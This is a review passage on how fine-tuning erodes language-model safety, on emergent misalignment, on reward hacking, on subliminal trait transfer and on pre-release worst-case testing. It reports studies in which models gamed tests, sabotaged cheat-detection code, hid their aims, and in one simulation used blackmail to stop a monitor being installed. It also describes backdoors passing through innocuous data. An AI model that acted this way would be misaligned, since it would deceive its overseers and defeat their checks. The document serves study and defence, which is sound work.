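In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) asked whether the damage comes from the new content or from the process of fine-tuning. They replaced the answers in Alpaca and Dolly with ones written by a Llama model with a billion weights, then trained that model on them. This did far less damage than training on the original answers. With Dolly's questions, safety improved after one pass through the data but ended slightly below its starting level.

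This result fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that a model forgets less when it trains on answers it was already likely to give. It also fits the first-words explanation, since the model's own answers open in its usual way. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it suggests that the mechanics of fine-tuning aren't the main problem. The result has limited practical use because people usually fine-tune a model to give answers it wouldn't otherwise give.

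### How reliable the measurements are

Most of these studies use one model to judge another's answers, and the judge's errors can look like a loss of safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council fine-tuned four small models on five harmless data sets. One set, ARC, consists of school science questions with answers such as "C". After training on it, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights often replied to harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a widely used safety judge, marked many of these replies as unsafe.

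Harmful answers rose from 6.8% to 35.8% in the best-scoring ARC version of another Qwen model, which has 8 billion weights. Much of that rise may be the same error. A model that answers "C" to a request for a weapon has lost its ability to refuse, but its answer is of no use to the person asking. The researchers recommend measuring the coherence of a model's answers as well as their safety.

The measured effect on safety also depends on the test questions. After the team trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on school mathematics, the model was clearly safer than the original on the SORRY-Bench benchmark but less safe on questions from BeaverTails-Intent.

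Judges also differ in whether they measure compliance with a request or the harmfulness of the answer. In Fraser and colleagues' tests, a model asked for political insults to use against a relative produced a mild remark about the economy, and the judge counted this as compliance. Training on Dolly made a second model, Mistral, give more toxic answers on average to requests for hate speech. The Llama model complied more often after the same training, but its answers hardly became more toxic.

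Results also vary by chance, even when the judge and questions stay the same. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tune five times with the same data and settings but different random seeds, the numbers that set things like the order of the examples. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 questions out of 440.

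The studies also found different effects from longer training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety usually got worse in the first one or two passes through the data and then improved. In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, safety got worse or stayed at the same poor level. The first pattern resembles the partial recovery of other abilities described in the previous section, but nobody has explained it.

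Another reason for caution about the second study is that it is unclear which versions of its two open models were used. Fraser and colleagues describe the models as instruction-tuned, but the paper links to the plain pre-trained versions. If the team used those, some of the increase in harmful answers may come from the models learning to follow instructions, rather than from losing refusals they had already learned.

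Using several judges doesn't fully solve the problem. Han and Takahashi took the majority verdict of three judges, but all three agreed on only 22.4% of about 276,000 judgements. For some models, relying on a single judge could make an apparent improvement in safety look like a decline. The majority verdict was also sometimes wrong. For example, some replies that began with a clear refusal counted as successful attacks.

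#### Which findings survive

The basic finding that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals still holds. Several teams have found it with different models, questions and judges. If fine-tuning were equally likely to raise or lower attack success, it would rise in at least nine of ten models only about 1% of the time. But the ten models aren't a random sample, so their average rise of 9.3 points is not an estimate for fine-tuned models in general.

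UltraMedical's result also holds up, because neither one-letter replies nor an unlucky random seed can explain it. The same judge scored UltraMedical and the model it was fine-tuned from on the same questions, and their scores differed by almost 60 points. Nearly half of UltraMedical's answers contained usable instructions.

Small differences are much less reliable. The other medical fine-tune's rise from 1.6% to 4.8% amounts to about 35 questions, and a judge whose ratings differ from people's 9% of the time could produce a change of that size. Judge error could also explain most of the differences in the similarity experiment, although their consistent direction makes them more believable. The Russian model and the Qwen fine-tunes that became too cautious are counterexamples to the claim that fine-tuning always makes models less safe.

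### What the remedies achieve and cost

A developer can add refusals to the new training data, restrict how the weights change, or repair the model afterwards. The table compares the first two approaches. Harm rates are comparable only within a row, because different rows use different tests.

| Remedy and source | Model and new task | Harmful answers before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | With the remedy | Task performance without → with the remedy |
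|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added safety data, Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 19.7–22.1% | Not given |
| Added safety data, Hsiung and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 3.3% | 32.3% | 21.7% | Quality 5.96 → 5.66 out of 10 |
| Added safety data, Hsiung and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, chat summaries | 3.3% | 29.7% | 2.7% | Summary score 51.0 → 51.2 |
| SafeLoRA, Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Llama-8B, mathematics | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.2% | Accuracy 68.5% → 67.8% |
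| SafeLoRA, Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Llama-1B, science | 9.4% | 10.8% | 8.3% | Accuracy 55.4% → 47.4% |
| SafeLoRA, Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Qwen-8B, science | 6.8% | 5.7% | 9.7% | Accuracy 77.7% → 75.9% |

#### Adding safety data

This is replay, the remedy for forgetting from the previous section, with refusals as the old examples. It is simple, adds little training, and never made safety worse in these experiments, but in the two Alpaca rows it removed only about a third to a half of the damage. Qi and colleagues tried 250, 500 and 1,000 safety examples, and 1,000 worked no better than 250.

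Adding safety examples worked much better for chat summaries, where they made up 3% of the data and brought the harm rate back to its starting level. One possible reason is that a harmful request looks very different from a chat to summarise, so the model can easily learn to treat the two differently. The Alpaca dataset contains many kinds of requests, which makes the distinction harder to learn.

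Hsiung and colleagues also tested a variant in which the safety examples contain a secret phrase, which the operator later adds to every conversation to trigger the refusals. With Alpaca, this cut the harm rate to 3.7%, but the quality score fell from 5.96 to 5.26. The method also depends on the operator controlling the prompt, so it suits a hosted model better than one that people can download.

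#### Restricting the changes

SafeLoRA requires only the weights of the model before and after its original safety training, with no safety data or further training. Its results vary too much for a developer to rely on it without testing. It halved the harm rate of the Llama model trained on mathematics with almost no loss of accuracy. When applied to the smaller Llama model trained on science, it reduced accuracy by 8 points and improved safety modestly.

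The SafeLoRA rows show the version with the highest accuracy. A developer can instead choose the version with the lowest harm rate. For the Llama mathematics model, this reduces harmful answers from 3.2% to 2.5%, but accuracy falls to 49.7%, so the model loses most of what it learned from fine-tuning.

#### Repairing the model afterwards

Behrouzi and colleagues report the largest improvement. Their method finds the safety-related neurons once in the original model, then retrains only those neurons in each fine-tuned version. It uses 20,000 training examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to ordinary ones. This reduced average attack success in the ten published models from 53.8% to 0.8%, compared with 44.5% in the original models. The method adjusts about 400,000 weights on average, in models with billions.

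The jailbreak prompts in the test came from the same collection as the harmful requests used for training, although the two sets did not overlap. The attack rate also doesn't measure how many harmless requests a model refuses, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score of zero.

Han and Takahashi measured that side effect in their Llama-3.2-1B group for three repairs that don't require retraining the fine-tuned model. The numbers are changes in points, and higher is better in every column.

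| Repair | Safety | Answering harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock, which adjusts the model's internal activity during use | +5.8 | −13.8 | −6.2 |
| RESTA, which adds a set of weight changes associated with safety | +5.9 | +1.6 | −0.5 |
| Safety Direction Adapter, their own small removable weight change | +8.5 | −2.1 | 0.0 |

SafetyLock improved safety about as much as RESTA did, but it made the models refuse many more harmless requests, which the safety column doesn't show. The last column is less informative because these small models scored only 7.3 out of 100 on general ability to begin with. The adapter also made three of the fine-tuned models worse overall, so an operator who applies it still has to test the result.

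An operator can also put a filter in front of the model without changing its weights. Li and colleagues did this with OpenBioLLM, another medical model, and unsafe answers fell from 61.8% to 0.1%. The filter, a small version of Llama Guard, also blocked 74 of 1,000 ordinary clinical questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had usually declined the dangerous questions while offering safe medical guidance. The filter replaced these answers with bare refusals, and the model's score for declining with guidance fell from 96.2 to 1.3.

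#### Who can apply them

A company that hosts fine-tuning can build such protections into every customer's training. OpenAI seems to have done this since 2023. When Fraser and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly through OpenAI's service, the model complied with fewer harmful requests than before, and the training log showed a safety evaluation. OpenAI doesn't disclose what it does during or after this training, so outsiders can't tell which measure caused the drop.

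Whoever has a copy of an open-weight model decides whether to repair its safeguards after fine-tuning. A well-meaning developer may not know that a repair is needed, and people can also remove the safeguards deliberately and cheaply.

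## How training on a narrow task can change behaviour broadly

If fine-tuning makes a model stop refusing harmful requests, this matters only when someone makes such a request. But fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to innocent questions on subjects unrelated to the new data. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and first produced it by training a model on bad code.

### The insecure-code experiment

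Betley, Warncke and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 exchanges in which a user asks for help with Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would do as ruler of the world.

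The effect appeared in several models, including GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, according to Nature Asia. After the training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code over 80% of the time. Nature Asia reports that it also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked philosophical questions, it proposed that AI should enslave humanity, and on other subjects it sometimes gave violent or dangerous advice.

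To calculate such a rate, researchers have a second model grade each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so gibberish doesn't count. The rate depends heavily on the questions. The 20% comes from eight questions that the team selected, and Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance.

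#### The security-class control

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control data sets, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe and reuse:

| Training data | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Help with a program | Flawed code, with no warning | About 20% for GPT-4o, on the eight questions |
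| Secure code | Help with the same program | Sound code | Close to none |
| Security class | Flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching | The same flawed code | Close to none |

The class version contains the same flawed programs, so learning to write bad code can't by itself explain the harmful answers. The secure-code version shows that fine-tuning on programming tasks isn't enough to cause them either. The main difference is what each exchange implies about the assistant. Slipping a security flaw into a stranger's program is careless or malicious, but writing one for a teacher is helpful.

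Later work found that models trained on the control data can also become misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the class data and then phrased the unrelated questions like requests for class materials. Misaligned answers rose from almost none to 7.1%, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. With the same phrasing, only 0.3% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, the class version led to, if anything, more misaligned answers (4.5% to 8.0%) than the insecure code did (1.8% to 5.2%). The original contrast is therefore good evidence about GPT-4o, but it may not hold for smaller models.

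### A character the model already knows

The leading explanation starts with pre-training, when a model learns to imitate many characters, some of them cruel or dishonest, from text by and about all kinds of people. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens one of those characters, because imitating it helps the model predict the examples and so lowers the loss. The character's habits aren't limited to programming, so the model can behave badly on other tasks too.

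A simplified calculation shows why the security class would make a difference. Treat training as gathering evidence about which character is speaking:

$$\text{odds}_{\text{after}}=\text{odds}_{\text{before}}\times\left(\frac{p_{\text{reckless}}}{p_{\text{careful}}}\right)^{n},$$

where n is the number of examples and the two p's are the probabilities that a reckless and a careful assistant would write such an answer. Suppose the odds of a reckless assistant start at about 1 to 1,000, and a reckless assistant is ten times as likely to supply flawed code without being asked. After three examples the odds are even, and after five they are 100 to 1. But a careful assistant would also supply flawed code to a teacher who wanted it. The ratio is then close to 1, and the odds barely move. Real fine-tuning adjusts weights instead of doing this sum, and it took thousands of examples, but the logic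 is similar.

#### Finding the character inside GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such characters directly. They first tested the original result more widely, having GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and personal finance, with correct and incorrect answers. Training on any of the incorrect sets caused broad misalignment, while training on the correct sets did not. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice.

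They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, in this case 2.1 million, most of them inactive at any moment. The team picked the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most after the harmful fine-tuning and adjusted them one at a time while the model answered. The feature with the most control over misalignment responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Several of the other influential features relate to sarcasm.

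When researchers used reinforcement learning to reward versions of OpenAI's o3-mini reasoning model for bad answers, the models' written reasoning sometimes included references to a "bad boy" persona.

#### Removing the character during training

If the character exists before fine-tuning, it should be possible to find it in the original model and block it. Nadaf tried this in July 2026 with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model processed the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the differences in internal activity mostly reflected how the speaker had been described. Nadaf reduced these differences to a few directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions. The directions for four unrelated fields overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

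During fine-tuning on bad advice, Nadaf's software then removed the part of the activity that lay along those directions:

$$h' = h - VV^{\top}h .$$

h is the model's activity at a given layer, and the columns of V are the directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Removing these directions reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. In the reverse test, Nadaf added the directions to a model that had not been trained on the bad advice. As the amount added increased, misaligned answers rose from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, and nearly all the answers were still coherent. A random addition had no such effect.

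This is strong evidence that a structure exists before the harmful training. It is weaker evidence for a remedy, because the model also stopped learning to give the bad advice, with its score for doing so falling from 0.902 to 0. The procedure may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, leaving little for the training to strengthen. Removing the directions after training, once the misalignment had formed, eliminated only 36% of it. All of these results come from one model.

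Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They traced the features to web pages with recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from the same content did.

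The format probably matters because an answer in a chat shows how the assistant behaves, while a story is about someone else. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar contrast without any training. When a prompt contained eight examples of bad financial advice presented as the assistant's own answers, 32.4% of the scored replies to other questions were misaligned, compared with 0.7% when the same advice was presented as documents.

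### Rival explanations

An alternative explanation is that fine-tuning makes the model forget some of what it learned in post-training, which may let older patterns from pre-training return. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, checked whether misaligned models do worst on the questions where the model did badly after pre-training alone, and found a correlation of only about 0.3. Wang and colleagues also repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Forgetting can't explain that result, because this version had no safety training to lose.

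A second alternative is that the cause lies in the training process. Becoming bad in general may be an easier way for a model to fit examples of bad medical advice than learning to give bad advice only about medicine. Zhang and colleagues looked for the narrow solution by varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. They found no version that fitted the data as well and behaved much better elsewhere. In most cases, misalignment grew as the loss on the training data fell. This explanation is compatible with the leading one, since an existing character could be what makes the broad solution easy.

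*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds that harmful training may make a model's characters less distinct. Models answered questionnaires in different roles before and after training, and the paper argues that those trained on insecure code became worse at keeping the roles apart.

These accounts are hard to rank because each rests on different models, data and training settings. The evidence for a pre-existing character is the most direct, since researchers can strengthen or weaken the effect by changing the relevant activity inside the model. But it doesn't explain why the effect is much stronger in some models than in others.

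### Separating misalignment from lost ability

A November 2026 benchmark measured those differences under one procedure. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 harmful data sets. For 12 of the sets, they also trained on a harmless control with the same prompts but good answers. They tested eight kinds of behaviour with 3,202 questions, leaving out any from the same field as the training data. A model trained on bad medical advice, for example, was not scored on its medical answers.

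For each behaviour, the benchmark calculates

$$\Delta_b=\frac{r_{\text{after}}-r_{\text{before}}}{1-r_{\text{before}}},$$

where r is the share of answers that show the behaviour. The result is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if every answer became bad. A rise from 50% to 65% gives 0.3, because the rate covered three-tenths of the distance to 100%.

The table gives averages over the 13 harmful data sets. The last two columns are changes in percentage points. Capability is a combined score on tests of science knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

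| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Dangerous content | Capability | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
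| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The harmless controls produced shifts close to zero, so neither the test questions nor fine-tuning in itself explains these numbers. Lost capability doesn't explain most of them either, because capability changed by no more than 1.7 points in six of the eight models. Ministral is less clear because it had both the largest shift and the largest loss of capability, and a less capable model will give more wrong answers that look like deception or hallucination.

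Size didn't predict susceptibility. The two newest models had the lowest scores, but Qwen3.8-27B's score may be due to its design, because Domingues and colleagues trained with LoRA, which left an important component unchanged in 48 of the model's 64 layers. Models already gave deceptive answers to 46% to 70% of the deception questions before training, so Gemma-4's shift of 0.425 corresponds to a rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points.

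The original eight questions can miss a great deal. Averaged over these eight models, the insecure-code data produced a misalignment rate of zero on those questions, but the longer test found a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. The 20% rate from the GPT-4o experiment is therefore a poor guide to what the same data will do to another model, though the two results don't conflict, since the models were different and the training here was fairly light. Each combination was trained only once, so chance differences between training runs could also affect the ranking.

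Even in strongly affected models, most answers stay normal. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice, using 1,344 answers from each. The shares of misaligned answers were 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%. Someone who asked only a few questions could easily get no misaligned answers.

#### Mixed data can hide the effect

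Real training data rarely consist entirely of bad examples. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples and found that misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature had already become more active at 5%, when the ordinary test still detected no misalignment.

Dubiński and colleagues found that the misbehaviour can survive mainly in response to prompts that resemble the harmful training data. They trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. Its misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% on ordinary questions, but rose to 22.3% when the instructions asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembled the code data. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes for other food. The model gave misaligned answers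 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but none to someone bored on a road trip.

Repairing a model has the same weakness. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 120 examples of secure code brought GPT-4o's misalignment down to 0.1% on their test. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour and also got close to zero on ordinary questions. With the Python instruction, misalignment fell greatly, but about 0.4% of answers were still misaligned.

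### Learning to cheat

Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without doing the task, is more likely to happen by accident than training on deliberately insecure code, and Cursor's invalid tool calls were an example. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* examined whether learning to cheat in this way also changes a model's behaviour on other tasks.

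MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pre-trained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments that the company had used to develop Claude (IBTimes UK, *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*). The model learned to pass tests without solving the problems. According to CyberScoop, it also cooperated with hackers, framed colleagues, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share its developers' aims. The security company Evoke Security (2025) gives rates of 12% for sabotaging code meant to detect cheating and 50% for hiding its aims. These figures come from different tests and don't measure how often the model misbehaved in general.

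In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result using the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B and 103 programming problems. The problems had deliberately wrong tests, so an honest solution would fail. The instructions hinted at two tricks: ending the program before the tests ran, and writing the expected answers directly into the code. After only 24 training steps, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. They also became more misaligned in simulated situations, including one where the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being installed. Models trained on a version of the problems with the loopholes closed showed no such increase.

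The researchers then made one change to the training, telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this case. It still learned to cheat, but its misalignment score was about the same as that of models that had never cheated. As in the security class example, the behaviour was the same but implied something different about the assistant. This fits the idea that models learn something about their own character from what they do.

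Before reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find faults, but this didn't reduce misalignment. The model's answers favoured cheating, even when challenged, yet after reinforcement learning it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models trained without the documents. A model's statements about a practice may therefore be a poor guide to how learning that practice will change it.

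Cheating doesn't always spread this far. Wang and colleagues trained a model from the o3-mini family that cheated on about 80% of programming tasks, and it scored 0% on their broad misalignment test, though it was more willing to remove safety checks and to claim results from tools it didn't have. Very little bad data may be enough to teach a model to cheat more widely. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) found that if 1% of the fine-tuning examples contained cheating, the habit resurfaced in later reinforcement learning and spread to other kinds of task.

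### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all these cases, a careful reader could in principle find the bad examples. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described a case where reading the data wouldn't help, and called it subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. Software discarded every reply that contained anything else. They then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the remaining numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's favourite.

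Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, write that Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but only for some animals in an open-weight Qwen model. Nief and colleagues repeated the Qwen experiment with 10,000 lists of numbers per data set. In their best setting with Qwen's usual instructions, training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves raised mentions of wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%.

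*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes one explanation for how numbers can carry a preference from a teacher model to a student. An instruction to love cats acts much like a fixed shift in the teacher's internal activity. This shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher generates, and a student with the same original weights can best imitate those numbers by learning a similar shift. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), removing the teacher's shift when producing the training data prevented the transfer. The explanation also accounts for why the effect is most consistent between models of the same origin, although *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between different models is possible when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

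The effect can persist through several generations of models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used each student model as the teacher of the next. The first student named owls in 55.6% of its answers and the tenth in 21.1%, while the original model named them in none of 300 answers. They chose two of their three chains because the teachers produced many usable lists, so the figures don't describe a typical chain.

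The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. When the system prompt from training was replaced with an empty one, the wolf figure fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. In that test, Vo and colleagues' tenth students stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity still showed the shift, so the trait was not necessarily gone.

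A favourite animal is harmless, and a student that says "owl" may have absorbed the idea of owls more than a liking for them. But *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites work in which the same process transmitted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's, such as a preference for a similar colour. A test for the teacher's exact trait would miss these related traits.

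### How likely ordinary business data are to do this

Training on correct data for a normal task seems unlikely to cause broad misalignment. The harmless controls in the November benchmark had almost no effect, and Nadaf found misaligned answers in 1.0% of cases after training on a harmless mixture, compared with 26.9% for a harmful one. The law firm's contract summaries look much more like the harmless sets, unless its lawyers regularly concealed unfavourable clauses.

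Training on ordinary human mistakes also appears less dangerous than training on the deliberately bad answers used in most experiments. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on real vulnerable code, poor mathematics answers and other flawed human data. Among the versions that remained coherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. But when Zhang and colleagues used chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site, even the most popular answers produced some broad misalignment, and the most unpopular ones produced more. The two teams used different models and tests, and nobody has yet explained the disagreement.

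Narrow training is more likely to change behaviour broadly when the data consistently show an assistant harming or deceiving the person it is supposed to help, when the model can earn reward by cheating, or when the training text comes from another model with an unknown fault. Small training runs carry this risk too, including runs on 6,000 examples, which use far less computation than the legal thresholds.

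No one knows how often any of this happens in practice. Most of these experiments used data that researchers had made harmful on purpose, so their rates are a poor guide to the average customer's fine-tune. It is also unclear how small a share of bad examples can create a hidden trigger like the fishing trip, or whether the newest models score low because of better training or because of how they were fine-tuned for the benchmark.

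## What tests before release can show about later versions

A developer who tests a model before release measures one set of weights, in one system, on one set of inputs. Later training changes the weights, new tools or instructions change the system, and users bring inputs the developer didn't test. Even a small change of subject can matter, as it did for the model trained on poisonous fish recipes.

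### What a clean result proves

Suppose a developer draws 300 harmful requests at random from those that users send, and the model refuses them all. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

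With 300 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, which would still allow up to 10,000 failures in a million similar requests. The calculation assumes that the test requests resemble real ones and that the answers are graded without mistakes. Automatic judges often make mistakes, and researchers usually write or select their questions, so the test requests rarely match real ones exactly.

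The bound doesn't cover fine-tuned copies, because each copy has its own failure rate and the formula doesn't relate these rates to one another. UltraMedical, for example, gave far more unsafe answers than the Llama model it was fine-tuned from.

To learn how fine-tuned copies behave, a developer has to test a sample of them. If 20 randomly drawn fine-tunes all pass, the same formula with n = 20 gives an upper bound of about 14% on the share that would fail. For the roughly 40,000 new Qwen derivatives mentioned earlier, that would allow up to 5,600 failures. Lowering the bound to 1% would require about 300 fine-tunes to be tested and all to pass.

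The 14% bound is too low if the test of each copy is short, because a copy that fails on one request in 200 has a 22% chance of getting through 300 requests without a failure. The bound also applies only to the population of fine-tunes that the developer sampled. Twenty models from Hugging Face are weak evidence about models that companies keep private, and weaker still about models made by people who want to remove the safeguards. Before release, there are no outside fine-tunes of the new model to sample, so the developer must make its own or use those of an earlier model.

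### The worst case within a budget

For the gravest risks, the share of bad copies is the wrong thing to measure, because one dangerous copy may be enough. Someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model won't choose a modification at random. The relevant quantity is the worst result that anyone could afford:

$$R^{*}(B)=\max_{m\,:\,c(m)\le B}R(m).$$

Here m is a way of modifying the model or the system around it, c(m) is its cost, R(m) is the risk posed by the result, and R\*(B) is the highest risk that any modification within the budget B can produce. If a developer tries 50 modifications within that budget, the highest risk among them is a lower bound on R\*(B). It isn't an upper bound, because the possible sets of training data are practically unlimited and an untried one may be worse.

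Even an unmodified model has too many possible inputs to check. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of 20 tokens, more than the number of particles in the known universe. Modifying the model adds further choices of data, step size and length of training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that testing every possible modification is impractical, and note that safeguards that withstand some modifications fail against others.

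If similar modifications always had similar effects, a developer could test a representative set and infer the effects of the rest. The two medical fine-tunes of that Llama model are a reason not to rely on this, because one stayed fairly safe and the other didn't, and nobody has established why.

The amount of training a fixed budget buys can also change after release. If the cost of a given training run halves every year, a modification that costs 80,000 dollars on release day costs 10,000 dollars three years later. R\*(B) can therefore rise for a fixed B even though the released weights stay the same.

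People who retrain a model can also share the cost. The evaluator METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains an open-weight model at length for its own purposes and then publishes the result. The next person can start from the start-up's version and pay only for the last step. When a model has been retrained several times in this way, the relevant budget is closer to the total spent on every round than to what the last person spent.

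### Fine-tuning as a test

A developer can't determine the worst that later versions of a model could do, but it can search for bad cases much more thoroughly than by testing only the finished model. For example, it can fine-tune the model before release and measure what the altered version can do.

#### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI tested how capable a malicious party could make the model in dangerous fields. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that an assessment of an open-weight release should cover the ways in which such a party could feasibly modify the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training internal versions of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed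 an adversary with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

The team compared the altered versions with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model at the "High" level would give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

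The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally level with or slightly ahead of the open-weight models. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and every version scored at or below o3. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" in either field, and the results contributed to the decision to release the original gpt-oss.

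On a set of long-form biology questions, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the human experts' baseline. Testing only the released version would have measured its refusals and missed its biology knowledge.

The comparison with other open-weight models was conservative in one respect, because the team didn't give those models the same extra training. Their worst-case abilities were probably higher than measured, which would make gpt-oss a smaller step beyond them.

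METR (2025) reviewed the method before release, within limits that OpenAI set. Recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days, for example, and OpenAI had the right to approve the published review. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR considered six of the 17 most urgent, and judged that OpenAI had implemented five of those and partly addressed the other.

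Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model other than OpenAI's whose developer had reported such a test before release. They add that researchers have concentrated on fine-tuning and done much less to study whether defences survive other changes, such as merging or quantisation.

#### Predicting risks that nobody has foreseen

Tests that alter a model may also be informative when its weights will stay private. Che and colleagues examined this by applying eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Unlearning means training a model to lose particular knowledge, in this case knowledge of biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. They saved eight versions from each method and added one published by others, making 65 models. They tried to bring the knowledge back with five tests that changed only the input and six that altered the model.

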